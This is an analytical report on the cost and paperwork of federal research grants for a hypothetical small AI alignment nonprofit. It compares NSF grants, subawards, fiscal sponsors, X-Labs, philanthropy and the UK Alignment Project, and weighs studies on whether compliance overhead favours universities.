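Two nonprofit cases are closer in size to the example. Auditors questioned $158,050 at BSCS Science Learning, a science-education organisation, in June 2022, and $14,847 at the Arctic Research Consortium of the United States, a small nonprofit, in August 2022. The NSF Office of Inspector General reports that NSF sustained both amounts in full but does not give the final disallowed amounts. The consortium may have repaid less than $14,847, just as the universities repaid less than auditors had questioned.

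Both cases took more than two years to resolve. An unresolved $15,000 is minor for a university, but a small nonprofit may have to disclose the dispute to donors and to other agencies considering it for an award, and keep some money in reserve until NSF decides.

MAGNET, a manufacturing-support group in Ohio, disputes 95 per cent of the $4.6 million that auditors questioned in a case outside NSF, Manufacturing Dive reports. It accepts a few administrative errors. Its president said the group had reviewed the audit finding by finding and documented its evidence, which is a lot of work for an organisation without a compliance office.

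### The False Claims Act

An honest mistake normally leads at most to repayment with interest. The False Claims Act applies when someone knowingly makes a false claim for government money, and it lets the government recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a director who signs payment requests for a year without looking at the time records could be at risk without intending to steal anything. If the false charges came to $20,000, the group could owe $60,000 before penalties. A former employee can also bring a case on the government's behalf and receive part of the money.

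A grantee can make a false certification each time it requests payment, as a recent university case shows. A professor who led NSF projects went on unpaid administrative leave, and the university didn't properly notify NSF for more than a year. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General, the university drew money on three awards more than 90 times during the absence, each time falsely certifying that it was following the award terms. The university returned more than $402,000, and NSF withheld another $84,000. The Justice Department declined to bring a False Claims Act case. A small group could make the same mistake if its lead researcher took a long leave and nobody remembered to notify NSF.

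NSF's recent settlements under the act mostly involve small companies in its Small Business Innovation Research programme, which funds commercial research:

- One company agreed to pay $152,500. It had charged NSF for staff costs that a forgiven pandemic loan had already covered, misrepresented other spending, and charged expenses from after the award ended.
- Another agreed to pay $225,000 and give up $299,947 in unpaid award money after doing research abroad. It also admitted that it had not properly tracked employees' time.
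- A third agreed to pay $185,000 at first and up to $315,000 more, depending on its revenue over five years, because its lead researcher worked full-time for another company.
- The largest recent settlement, $1.5 million, concerned a company that had failed to disclose its majority ownership by venture capital firms.

Several of these cases depended on eligibility rules that don't apply to an ordinary research grant, so they don't show how often nonprofits face such claims. Charging twice for the same salary is a more realistic danger for an alignment group. If a foundation grant already pays for all of a researcher's time and the group also charges 60 per cent of that time to NSF, it has the same basic problem as the company with the pandemic loan. The time records the group must keep anyway would show the overlap.

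Defending a case can cost more than the disputed charge. At $500 an hour, a lawyer's bill for contesting a $15,000 disallowance would exceed that amount after 30 hours. Under the eCFR text, a recipient can't charge its legal costs to an award if a proceeding over a violation ends in a fine, disallowed costs or a finding of liability for fraud. If it settles a case brought by the federal government, it can charge them only if the settlement expressly allows it. When legal costs are recoverable, the limit is generally 80 per cent, and the government usually withholds payment until the case is over. A recipient can never charge the cost of appealing an agency's final decision, so it would have to pay for an appeal with private money.

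## Adding up the cost and comparing other routes to the money

The hypothetical nonprofit would bear about $208,000 in extra spending, lost research time and unpaid overhead on the one-year award of $1,023,000. Other ways of funding the same project avoid some of that cost, but they usually involve a fee, less control over the research or a narrower choice of subject.

### The total for the example award

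The calculation assumes that the operations manager has no spare time, so the group must buy extra hours of help at $80 each. That rate is the manager's $160,000 cost divided by about 2,000 working hours. The extra hours are not part of the $396,000 of yearly overhead used for the indirect-cost figures, so the table doesn't count them twice.

| Item | Assumption and its basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
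| Set-up | 100 hours for policies, account codes and registration, plus $4,000 for outside advice; a guess based on NSF's questionnaire for new applicants | $12,000 |
| Yearly fixed work | 200 hours, as assumed for running the award | $16,000 |
| Work on this award | 300 hours, as assumed for running the award | $24,000 |
| Researchers' records and reports | 2 per cent of their $600,000 of project time; a guess | $12,000 |
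| Single audit | $15,000 more than an ordinary audit, plus 40 hours of staff time; both guesses | $18,200 |
| Expected repayment | One chance in ten of repaying 2.6 per cent of the award; the percentage comes from NSF audits, the chance is a guess | $2,600 |
| **Cost of complying** | | **$84,800** |
| Unrecovered overhead | True rate of 30 per cent, flat rate of 15 per cent | $123,000 |
| **Total** | | **$207,800** |

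The 2.6 per cent is Georgetown's 5.5 per cent rate of questioned costs multiplied by the 47 per cent of questioned costs that NSF disallowed at six other universities. Even if the group were certain to lose that share, it would repay about $26,000, much less than the overhead it never recovers.

The least certain figure is the researchers' time. If records and reports took 10 per cent of it instead of 2 per cent, the total would rise by $48,000.

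The table leaves out the cost of winning the award, about $62,000 of staff time based on NSF's estimate of hours and its 2026 success rate. A private application would take some of that work too. The table also leaves out the expected loss from early termination, about $16,000 if the risk is 5 per cent, and any interest on money borrowed while waiting for reimbursement.

### How the share changes with the size of the award

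The same assumptions give a rough cost for other one-year awards. Set-up and yearly work stay the same. Half of the 300 hours of work on the award stays fixed, and the other half grows with the award's size. Researchers' records, repayment risk and unrecovered overhead grow in proportion to the award. The audit applies from $1 million and costs twice as much at $5 million.

| Total award | Cost of complying | Share of award | Unrecovered overhead | Both together | Share of award |
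|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $44,000 | 29.3% | $18,000 | $62,000 | 41.3% |
| $500,000 | $53,000 | 10.6% | $60,000 | $113,000 | 22.7% |
| $1 million | $85,000 | 8.5% | $120,000 | $205,000 | 20.5% |
| $5 million | $208,000 | 4.2% | $601,000 | $809,000 | 16.2% |

Compliance costs seven times as large a share of the smallest award as of the largest. A small first award is therefore a poor bargain on its own, although the group can reuse its policies and federal record later. Six people couldn't spend $5 million on research in a year, so the last row describes an organisation several times larger, which would almost certainly negotiate an indirect-cost rate. If the negotiation cost $30,000 and the agency accepted the true rate of 30 per cent, the total would fall to $238,000, or 4.8 per cent of the award.

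### A subaward under a university

A group that joins a university's project doesn't submit the proposal, deal with the agency's grants officer or close the main award. It must still follow the cost principles and purchasing rules, keep time records and count the money towards the audit threshold. If joining the project cut the set-up work and the work on the award by a third, the group would save $12,000.

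The university takes on more work than it gets paid for. MTDC includes only the first $50,000 of each subaward, so a university with a 55 per cent indirect cost rate would collect only $27,500 for monitoring a partner that spends more than $1 million and has no record of managing federal awards. A research office might reasonably decline the arrangement, or ask for monthly invoices with every receipt attached.

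The university's lead researcher answers to the agency for the science, so if the group wants to drop an experiment and the lead disagrees, the lead will usually prevail. Before it signs, the group should therefore settle who owns the code, who can publish and who decides on changes. If the agency terminates the university's award, the group's money stops too, even if its own work was going well. A subaward may still be the only way to take part in a program, as with AI Forge, where the administrator must approve outside partners.

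### A fiscal sponsor

A fiscal sponsor can take over most of the administration. It signs the award, keeps the accounts, runs payroll and includes the spending in its own single audit. The researchers still have to record their time and justify their purchases to the sponsor's staff.

Sponsors usually charge a percentage of the money they handle. If we assume a fee of 8 per cent, a sponsor would charge about $82,000 on the example award, almost exactly what the group would spend on complying by itself. On a $150,000 award, the sponsor would charge $12,000, while complying alone would cost $44,000. Researchers would still have to keep records under a sponsor, so the sponsor is cheaper only for one-year awards up to roughly $600,000.

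A sponsor normally recovers its administrative costs through its own indirect-cost rate, so the group can't add the fee to a federal budget as a separate line. Instead, the sponsor and the group divide the overhead that the government pays. With $123,000 of overhead and an $82,000 fee, only $41,000 would be left for the project's office and management.

The sponsor's board must also be able to refuse a purchase, a hire or a whole line of research, because the sponsor is legally responsible for the money. That may never matter to a group studying deception in small models, but a sponsor might well hesitate over experiments on cyberattacks. The hypothetical nonprofit already has its own charitable status, so it would also have to move the project and probably its researchers into another organisation. Some sponsors don't accept federal money.

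### A fixed amount award

Under the eCFR text, a fixed amount award requires no financial reports, because the agency pays an agreed price for results instead of checking costs. The group must still keep its records for an audit, get approval for a change of lead researcher or scope, and certify at the end that it completed the work. The spending still counts towards the single audit threshold.

If this halved both the work on the award and the researchers' record-keeping, the group would save $18,000. It might save less, because it needs good cost data to agree on the price and good records in case anyone later questions it.

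The group can choose how it reaches the agreed results but has much less freedom to change them. Suppose it agrees to deliver a method that detects 90 per cent of a model's deceptive answers. If the method detects only 60 per cent, the agency can reduce the payment, even though the failure may be scientifically useful. An agreement to run a specified set of experiments and publish the findings would avoid this problem. The group also bears the risk of rising prices, for example if compute costs $50,000 more than expected.

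This route will largely close to new awards if OMB adopts its 2026 proposed rule.

### A small-business award or a contract

Federal small-business research programmes fund companies, so the hypothetical nonprofit can't apply. Creating a subsidiary wouldn't normally help, because a company that a nonprofit controls generally fails the ownership test. The researchers would have to found a separate company and give the agency a credible plan for a product, such as software that monitors AI agents for business customers.

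A company avoids the single audit, and its award can include a profit. Agencies can still examine its costs and eligibility, as the False Claims Act settlements show. An alignment group that kept its nonprofit and also opened a company would have to separate the two organisations' staff time especially carefully.

A nonprofit can compete for an ordinary contract. If the contract will reimburse its costs, officials must first be satisfied with its accounting system. They check that it separates direct from indirect costs, tracks costs by contract, connects payroll to time records and removes unallowable charges. The preparation is much the same as for a grant, but a weakness that might add a condition to a grant can block a contract.

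A fixed-price contract usually avoids the accounting review, but the agency decides what it is buying and may restrict publication. This makes it a better fit for a group selling an evaluation it already knows how to run than for one investigating an open question.

### Other transactions and the X-Labs initiative

An other transaction can remove far more of the paperwork because its terms are negotiable and the Uniform Guidance doesn't apply automatically, but only agencies with the legal authority can use one. If negotiating the terms took 40 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour, it would cost $20,000, more than the whole set-up cost for the example grant.

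The largest current opportunity for independent research teams is NSF's X-Labs initiative, launched in May 2026 with up to $1.5 billion over ten years to build "platform technologies" that other researchers and companies can use. NSF wants teams to go beyond papers and datasets and develop early concepts or prototypes until private investors will pay to expand them.

The original solicitation from NSF sets out three phases:

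| Phase | Length | NSF's expected maximum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 12 months | $1.5 million in total | Plan the lab and meet the first milestones |
| 1 | 24 to 36 months | $50 million a year | Build the technology |
| 2 | Variable | None stated | Refine the technology or create related ventures |

Only teams that complete Phase 0 can compete for Phase 1. *NSF Experiments With New Kind of Science Funding* compares the $1.5 million for Phase 0 with about $200,000 for a typical NSF project, so even this planning phase is large by the agency's standards.

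#### What X-Labs asks of a team

Zhang (2025) reports in *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams* that the awards fall outside NSF's normal grant rules. Rebecca Chmiel, one of the programme's directors, said this would reduce administrative work and give teams more autonomy. A team would therefore have no de minimis rate to calculate and no standard list of changes that need approval, unless its negotiated agreement restored some of those rules.

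Applying is also easier at first. The written proposal is limited to eight pages, and NSF asks for a budget, milestones and detailed disclosures only from teams it invites to give an oral presentation. Teams that aren't invited therefore avoid most of the work. All lead organisations still need a SAM registration, and the proposal must come with a conflict-of-interest statement.

During Phase 0, the team must write plans for data, intellectual property, research security and governance. It must also write milestones for Phase 1 and three alternative budgets, from essential to comprehensive. In a six-person group, this work could easily take as long as the grant paperwork it replaces, although more of the effort goes into planning the research.

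NSF pays only after it has accepted a milestone, and it wants Phase 0 payments scheduled quarterly. If the hypothetical group spent its $900,000 evenly and waited a month after each quarter for acceptance and payment, it would need about $300,000 of its own cash, compared with $173,000 under a grant with monthly reimbursement. The group could ask for an early payment tied to the kickoff meeting, which NSF requires in the first month.

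In Phase 1, a team receives basic funding for submitting regular reports, but most of the money depends on meeting milestones for measurable technical progress. NSF expects even good teams to miss some ambitious targets, and a team can ask to renegotiate them. A missed target still leaves a budget shortfall, which a negative result on a grant would not.

The independence rules suit a small nonprofit unusually well. By Phase 1, a team should control its own spending, hiring, partnerships, research direction and intellectual property, and make decisions in days, as the hypothetical group already does. A university laboratory would have to free itself from much of its parent institution's control, and a project under a fiscal sponsor would have a similar problem. NSF lets such teams use a host organisation in Phase 0 while they set up their own governance. *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative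 promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that NSF later changed its independence "test" to an "assessment" without fixed pass marks.

The staffing rules are harder to meet. Senior researchers must normally work full-time on the lab by the start of Phase 1, so the hypothetical group's five researchers would have to give up their privately funded interpretability project. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including dual citizens, can't hold senior roles but can work in other positions.

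#### Topics and first selections

A proposal must match one of the topics that NSF has announced. There are five for 2026 and 2027, according to NSF:

- scientific instruments for sensing and imaging
- quantum interconnects and integrated photonics
- Super Intelligence for Physical Systems, which NSF called "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems" when it announced the topic in September
- From Sequence to Function, on designing proteins and genomes
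- Computation at the Limit of Physics, on energy-efficient computing

The third is the closest to AI safety, but it concerns robots, sensors and other machines that act in the physical world. A study of deceptive language models would not fit, though a team developing a new way to keep robots under control when they lose their connection might. Proposals are due on 7 January 2027, and an organisation can lead at most two per topic, according to CU Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*.

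Two general exclusions would cause trouble for many alignment groups even under a more suitable topic. NSF won't fund technology that already attracts substantial industry or venture investment, or projects whose main aim is to build a testbed. A group could respond to the first exclusion by arguing that companies invest in language models but neglect ways to oversee them. NSF invited the public to suggest further topics until 30 October 2026, so it may add one that covers such work.

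On 7 December 2026, NSF announced that it intended to give Phase 0 awards to seven teams, all in scientific instrumentation. They include Theia Labs at Convergent Research, which aims to map proteins and sugars inside tissue, and the Living Intelligence Observatory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which plans AI-based microscopes. Both hosts are established. Convergent, a nonprofit, has spent almost $400 million building independent research organisations. At the maximum of $1.5 million each, the seven awards would use less than 1 per cent of the initiative's money, so they are weak evidence of who will receive the large Phase 1 awards.

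#### Watney's case for flexible funding

In August 2025, Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposed a larger version of X-Labs in IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*. He argues that most federal science money pays one lead investigator for a project specified in advance, but using AI for scientific discovery often requires engineers, shared computing and a permanent team that can change direction when an experiment fails.

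Watney would give 25 independent labs $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, and let no more than 70 per cent of them renew. Some labs would do open-ended basic science, some would build a particular tool or dataset, and others would pass the money on to promising researchers. New teams could first get planning grants of $1 million to $3 million. In an interview with Zhang, Watney argued that constantly seeking permission and the next grant pushes scientists towards short-term, incremental work.

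The proposal's examples include AlphaFold, a company's AI system for predicting protein structures, and Evo 2, a philanthropic institute's model for analysing genomes. These show that teams with stable funding can do important work without ordinary grants. But the list contains only successes, and some of those organisations had far more money than an X-Lab would. IFP claims that leading scientists spend nearly half their time on grant writing, but the Federal Demonstration Partnership's similar figure covers all requirements, not just proposals.

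NSF adopted Watney's legal mechanism and yearly award size, but its programme is narrower. It averages $150 million a year, compared with $250 million to $1.25 billion for 25 labs under Watney's proposal, and it pays for milestones on chosen topics. Watney told Zhang that the model should also support more basic research. For an alignment group that mainly produces understanding, the focus on milestones and chosen topics could matter more than the reduced paperwork.

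Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, makes a more modest argument in *A New Model for Science Funding*, an interview with Ruiz (2026). He says nobody knows which kinds of funding will work best as AI changes research, so NSF should try several and fund some teams instead of projects. This justifies an experiment without assuming that independent labs are better, as long as NSF measures the results and closes labs that don't work.

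#### Objections to X-Labs

The most heated dispute about X-Labs is over where its money comes from. *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* (Mervis, 2026) reports that NSF cut the budgets of hundreds of basic science programmes by 20 to 30 per cent or more in 2026, although its overall budget fell only 3 per cent. Unnamed sources suspected that the agency was freeing up money for X-Labs. *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%* (van Deelen, 2026) notes that Congress hadn't provided money for the initiative in that year's budget.

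Daniel Correa, who leads the Federation of American Scientists, rejects the accusation in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026). Correa writes that NSF's technology directorate is paying for X-Labs from its own budget and that the programme takes only about 2 per cent of NSF's funds. Correa has promoted similar organisations since 2020 and so isn't neutral, but the figures give this account some support. Mervis reports rumours that NSF was holding back at least $1 billion in one year. X-Labs would need an average of $150 million a year, so it could explain a sum that large only if NSF were setting aside most of the decade's money at once.

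Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called the X-Labs initiative a "terrible idea" in an interview for Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’*. He objects that the administration is cutting basic research to pay for an experiment. This objection would be much weaker if Congress gave X-Labs new money. Julia Phillips, a former member of NSF's governing board, also objects to the commercial focus, because new technology depends on discovery research.

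Correa cites the economist Pierre Azoulay as sceptical of using government money to expand independent labs. Large institutes can develop their own hierarchies and patronage, while a researcher with a grant has several possible funders and can often move to another university. Watney also concedes that a large award makes it more important to choose the right team and harder to supervise that team without interfering.

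The unfinished terms are a more immediate problem for a small applicant. Rock-Torcivia found that when the first proposals were due in July, NSF hadn't published its criteria for choosing Phase 1 teams, and its officials couldn't say how much a team might spend on laboratory infrastructure. A university can assign a lawyer and wait for answers, but a six-person group might spend nine months planning an X-Lab and then be rejected under criteria that weren't available when it applied.

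### Philanthropic money

A private grant avoids nearly all the federal compliance work. The group needs no SAM registration, federal time records or single audit, and it can buy a server without collecting quotes unless its own policy requires them. It still needs honest accounts, a budget and usually a report to the donor. If the donor restricts the money to one project, the group must be able to show that it spent the money on that project.

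When Open Philanthropy invited proposals on technical AI safety in 2025, it first asked for an expression of interest of up to 300 words and aimed to reply within two weeks. Promising applicants then wrote a full proposal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has made most of its grants in rounds, with a faster option for organisations that couldn't wait for one. An NSF applicant should allow at least seven months before receiving any money.

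Private funders' overhead policies vary, and the form of the grant matters more than the overhead percentage. A project grant with 10 per cent for overhead would leave the hypothetical group worse off than the federal flat rate would. A grant for general operations, like the one to Timaeus, needs no overhead rate.

After $84,800 of compliance costs, the $1,023,000 federal award leaves the group about $938,000. An unrestricted private grant of that size would be worth about as much, before counting the time spent applying to the donor and reporting back. If the group also subtracts the expected cost of winning the federal award and an allowance for the risk of termination, the equivalent private grant falls to about $860,000. For a $150,000 federal award, the equivalent is only $106,000, even before those two deductions.

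Private money has its own risks. Income can fall sharply, as Redwood Research's did, and a group with two or three donors can lose most of its funding when one of them changes strategy. Donors seldom approve individual experiments, but a group may choose its next project to suit the subjects they like to fund. Federal money can reduce this dependence on donors, which may make an award worth taking even when the money alone wouldn't justify the compliance costs.

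### When each route is the better choice

| Route | Better choice when |
|---|---|
| Direct federal grant | The group expects several awards of $500,000 or more, can finance at least three months of work and wants to lead the research |
| Subaward | The programme excludes nonprofits, or the group wants federal experience and shares a research question with a university it trusts |
| Fiscal sponsor | The award is a one-off below about $600,000, and the sponsor already manages federal money |
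| Fixed amount award | The group can specify the results and predict the cost, and the agency still offers this type of award |
| Small-business award | The researchers already run a company and want to sell what they develop |
| Contract | An agency needs a defined service, and the group can accept its limits on publication |
| Other transaction | The work fits an announced topic, the senior staff can commit full-time and the group can wait for milestone payments |
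| Philanthropy | A donor offers roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the federal amount without restrictions, or the group needs the money within a few months |

The hypothetical group should take an unrestricted private grant of $900,000 over its federal award if it can choose only one. If no donor offers that much, the direct award is still worth accepting as long as donors will pay for the overhead it doesn't cover. Starting the project in July would avoid the $18,200 single audit, and advance payment would reduce the cash the group needs.

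## Testing whether the overhead steers money to universities and contractors

Compliance would cost the hypothetical nonprofit about 8 per cent of its $1,023,000 award, while a university would spread much of the same work over hundreds of awards. An unequal burden doesn't necessarily change who gets the money, though. Small groups could be missing from federal programmes because eligibility rules exclude them, the topics don't suit them or they have better offers.

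### The claim and what it predicts

The claim is that compliance overhead makes a small group less likely than a university to apply for federal money, win it or keep it, even when both are eligible and would propose equally good research. Modest effects at each step could compound. If overhead made the group's chances a fifth lower than the university's at all three steps, the group would end up with federal funding about half as often (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

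Overhead should discourage applications for small awards much more than for large ones. A proposal costs the hypothetical group $12,000 in staff time. At NSF's 2026 success rate of about 19 per cent, the expected return is $181,000 for an award worth $938,000 after compliance costs, but only about $20,000 for a $150,000 award, which is worth $106,000 after those costs. If the group's odds fell to one in ten, the small award would no longer be worth applying for, while the large one would still be worthwhile at one in fifty.

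If compliance overhead steers money to universities and contractors, small groups should be scarcest among small awards and more common where an agency eases the rules. Some should also keep their federal spending just below the threshold for a new rule. The best evidence on these predictions comes from outside AI safety.

### Who receives the money

The federal programmes closest to AI safety have mostly funded universities. Only universities and military academies can lead an AI Forge project, and the winners NSF named for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems were all universities except for one university-affiliated institute. But the NSF list is very weak evidence about overhead, because the programme made only 11 awards. Even if independent nonprofits would have won one award in ten on average with no compliance burden, there would be about a 31 per cent chance that none of them won any of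 the 11.

The accounts of the best-known safety nonprofits show little sign of federal money. Redwood Research's revenue of $22,000 in 2024 rules out a large federal award that year, and FAR.AI named no federal agency among the main backers of its expansion. METR's contributions could include government grants, and any of the three could have received a small subaward. Accounts also don't show unsuccessful applications, so a group that has never held a federal award may have applied for several.

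NSF funds independent nonprofits in other fields, such as the Arctic Research Consortium of the United States and BSCS Science Learning, so compliance overhead evidently doesn't keep out every small organisation. Two examples can't show how many others it deters.

Small firms get a sizeable share of defence research money, but newcomers find it harder to get in. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) reports that smaller firms receive about a third of the Defense Department's research spending. The large "prime" contractors in the study accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of all defence contract value between 1976 and 2019. In the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, where every applicant is small, only about a quarter of the Defense Department's 2019 winners had not won in the previous three years, compared with about half at the Energy Department.

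Size does not easily explain that gap, since both departments were choosing among small companies. Howell and colleagues suggest that the Defense Department offers so many similar research contracts that a small firm can support itself on them. Critics call such firms "SBIR mills". Knowing the paperwork would help a company win these contracts, but so would knowing what the officials want to buy.

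### Other reasons a small group might be missing

An eligibility rule like AI Forge's would exclude the group even if federal grants involved no paperwork. But some eligibility rules exist because of the paperwork, such as NSF's general refusal to fund unaffiliated individuals. A study that compared only eligible applicants would leave out anyone excluded for that reason, and so understate the influence of compliance overhead.

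Reviewers may also prefer people with a track record. The Air Force evaluators in the SBIR study, for example, scored the team's qualifications along with its technology and commercial prospects. Five well-published researchers could impress the reviewers with their research record and still worry a grants officer because they have no earlier awards or audits. The grants officer's doubts stem from the compliance rules, unlike the reviewers' preference for experienced researchers.

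Topic fit probably matters a good deal. A group that studies deceptive language models might reasonably skip both Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and X-Labs without considering the work of keeping time records.

Citizenship limits, such as the X-Labs rule on senior roles, can restrict a small team more than a university. A university can often put another professor in charge, but if the rule excluded one of the hypothetical group's five researchers, the group would lose a fifth of its candidates for senior posts. The rule applies to only one programme, so it explains little about NSF's ordinary grants.

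Many safety groups can also turn to private funders. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million, an average of more than $450,000 each. They include Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation funded to work on monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Universities compete for private safety money too, and the California Institute of Technology was also a recipient.

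Private money and compliance overhead can combine to steer a group away from federal grants. Suppose the hypothetical group has time for one proposal, and a private application would bring an expected $190,000. The NSF proposal would bring $181,000 after compliance costs and $197,000 without them, so those costs would lead the group to choose the private funder. If the private application were worth $300,000, the group would choose it even without compliance costs. Overhead is therefore most likely to change the decision when the two options are close in value.

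Some groups may not want government money on any terms, because they fear political pressure or want to criticise official policy freely. It is hard to say how common this is. The UK AI Security Institute lists Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, as an adviser to its Alignment Project, so at least one leader in the field is willing to work with a government funder.

Officials' habits can also favour established contractors. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) discusses Crane Lopes's review of why the Defense Department makes so little use of other transactions, agreements whose flexible terms can attract commercial firms. Lopes, a former general counsel of DARPA, cites a lack of training and an institutional bias towards traditional contracts. If Lopes is right, letting agencies waive rules won't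 help newcomers much unless officials also learn to use that freedom.

### The Air Force's open competitions

The Air Force has tested open-ended competitions as a way of bringing in new organisations. Since 2018 it has run two kinds of SBIR competition side by side. In a Conventional competition, it asks for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In an Open competition, a company can propose any technology it thinks the Air Force might need.

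Howell and colleagues compared companies that narrowly won an SBIR award with companies that narrowly lost. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many of the top-ranked proposals won. Companies just above and just below the cut-off should be similar except for the award, so winning probably caused any later difference between them. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before.

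| Later outcome | Effect of winning an Open award | Effect of winning a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | Chance rises by 11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | Chance rises by about 12 points | No significant effect |
| At least one patent | Chance rises by 8.9 points | Possibly a small reduction |
| Further SBIR awards | No effect | Chance rises, though the estimate is only weakly significant |

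The estimates for Open awards are imprecise, but their direction stayed the same in many alternative tests. As an illustration, Aevum, a company that designs drone-launched rockets, won a $50,000 Open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract two months later.

Differences between the applicants could explain part of the gap. Companies in Open competitions were less likely to have held defence contracts, more likely to have venture capital already (9.7 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent) and slightly smaller, with an average of 18 employees instead of 23. But among 507 companies that had applied to a Conventional competition before trying an Open one, winning an Open award still raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the Conventional programme, awards on less specific topics also led to more patents than awards on very specific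 ones.

In the study, the Air Force attracted companies with fewer defence ties by changing what it asked for, without simplifying the application or the contract. This is useful evidence for a rival explanation, that what funders ask for keeps newcomers out. The study didn't test the effect of paperwork, because both kinds of competition used the same review and contracting process. However, Open awards were worth about $50,000, compared with $150,000 for Conventional ones. If a fixed compliance burden were the main thing keeping newcomers out, the smaller awards should have put them off more.

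The results on repeat winners suggest something similar. Knowledge of what the Air Force wanted to buy explains the Conventional winners' later SBIR awards better than experience with federal paperwork does, since Open winners went through the same process and gained no such advantage. The statistical result is weak, so this is only a hint.

The comparison has limits for an alignment nonprofit. A company may accept a poorly paid first award because it could lead to a large military contract or attract investors, but a nonprofit that studies deception has no comparable prospect. SBIR companies are also exempt from the single audit. The study is strong evidence that narrow topics make awards less useful. Its evidence on who applies is weaker because it only compares applicants, but it still suggests that a broader NSF call on AI safety might help small groups more than a shorter purchasing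 checklist would.

### What organisations do near a threshold

Studies of thresholds come closer to testing the rules themselves. If a rule applies only above a certain amount, organisations that find it costly should cluster just below that amount. Economists call this bunching, and its size indicates roughly how much they will give up to avoid the rule.

#### Federal purchases

Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied the dollar limit above which federal officials and suppliers must follow the full procurement rules instead of simplified procedures. The government raised the limit from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2011, so Carril could compare the contracts that agencies signed before and after the change.

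Contracts clustered heavily just below the limit. Officials split some large purchases into smaller ones, but other purchases above the limit didn't happen at all. Carril estimates that raising the limit from $100,000 to $150,000 led to more than 4,000 extra contracts a year, worth $546 million. These made up 7.5 per cent of all contracts between $50,000 and $300,000. The effect was probably larger for purchases between $100,000 and $150,000, the only ones the change directly affected.

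In Carril's model, the full rules impose an average compliance cost of $12,800 per contract, or almost 13 per cent of a $100,000 contract. This is good evidence that procedural rules can stop federal transactions that both sides would otherwise want.

This evidence is weaker for grants, which have different rules and different people applying them. An overall fall in contracts also doesn't show whether small suppliers lost more than large ones. A fixed cost should weigh more on a small supplier, but an official who wants to avoid the extra work might prefer a small purchase from a small firm.

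Suppose ten independent nonprofits would win federal AI safety awards if compliance cost nothing, and overhead deters them at twice the 7.5 per cent rate. Eight or nine would still win. An effect of that size would reduce the number of small recipients, but it couldn't explain why a long list of awards included none.

#### Nonprofit audits

St.Clair (2016), in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Regulatory Thresholds*, examined a rule much closer to the single audit. Before July 2014, New York required charities that asked for donations to have an accountant review their accounts once revenue passed $100,000, and to have a full audit once it passed $250,000. St.Clair used tax data on 30,841 New York charities to compare the number at each revenue level with a smooth curve and with the pattern in other states.

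New York had too many charities just below both limits and too few just above them, while the other states showed no such pattern. The preferred estimates, which follow charities' growth over time, suggest that the average charity near the $100,000 limit reported about $1,300 less revenue than it otherwise would have, and the average charity near the $250,000 limit about $1,400 less. The charities just below the limits didn't grow unusually fast the next year, so they probably weren't just postponing income. Some may have received the money and not reported it.

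These responses are small. The extra charities just below the $250,000 limit were only about 0.1 per cent of the sample. One accounting firm in the New York area charged $8,000 to $20,000 for an audit, so the average charity gave up far less revenue than an audit would have cost. Many charities can't control their revenue to within a few thousand dollars, and some need audited accounts for their funders anyway. Cai and Choi (2019), in *Regulatory Thresholds and Compliance with Audit Requirements*, looked for the same behaviour across the states, nearly half of which require audits of nonprofits above a certain revenue.

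St.Clair's study strongly supports the idea that audit rules influence nonprofits, but suggests that the influence is usually modest. Nonprofits could respond more strongly to the federal single audit, because they have more control over their federal spending than over their total revenue. They can decline an award, take less overhead or start the project in July. The evidence on the single audit threshold is anecdotal. *Updates to the Single Audit Threshold*, a guide from an accounting firm, notes that some nonprofits deliberately keep their federal funding below it, at least for a time.

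If the hypothetical nonprofit gave up $24,600 of overhead to stay under $1 million, its response would be far larger than the average in New York. It would still accept the award and do the research, so this kind of bunching reduces what a small group receives without necessarily sending the money to a university.

### The UK's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund open to nonprofits, offers a more direct comparison. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched it in July 2025 with support from other governments, philanthropies and AI companies. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60.

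#### Applying

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* treats academic institutions, nonprofits and companies as eligible, with additional terms for companies. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. A nonprofit must be a legal entity registered in its own country, so a US 501(c)(3) qualifies.

In the first stage, applicants submit an outline of the project and a description of its deliverables, each up to 500 words, and up to 200 words about the budget. Only shortlisted applicants write a full proposal, and each works with a research sponsor from the programme for about four weeks. The original timetable allowed one week for the first decision and at most about ten weeks from the deadline to final decisions. NSF's scientific review can take up to six months.

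At most 7.5 per cent of applicants won, compared with about 19 per cent at NSF, but the short first stage makes failure much cheaper. If an expression of interest takes 15 hours and a full proposal another 80, the expected time per award is about 335 hours:

- 15 hours × 800 applications ÷ 60 awards = 200 hours
- 80 hours × 101 full proposals ÷ 60 awards = 135 hours

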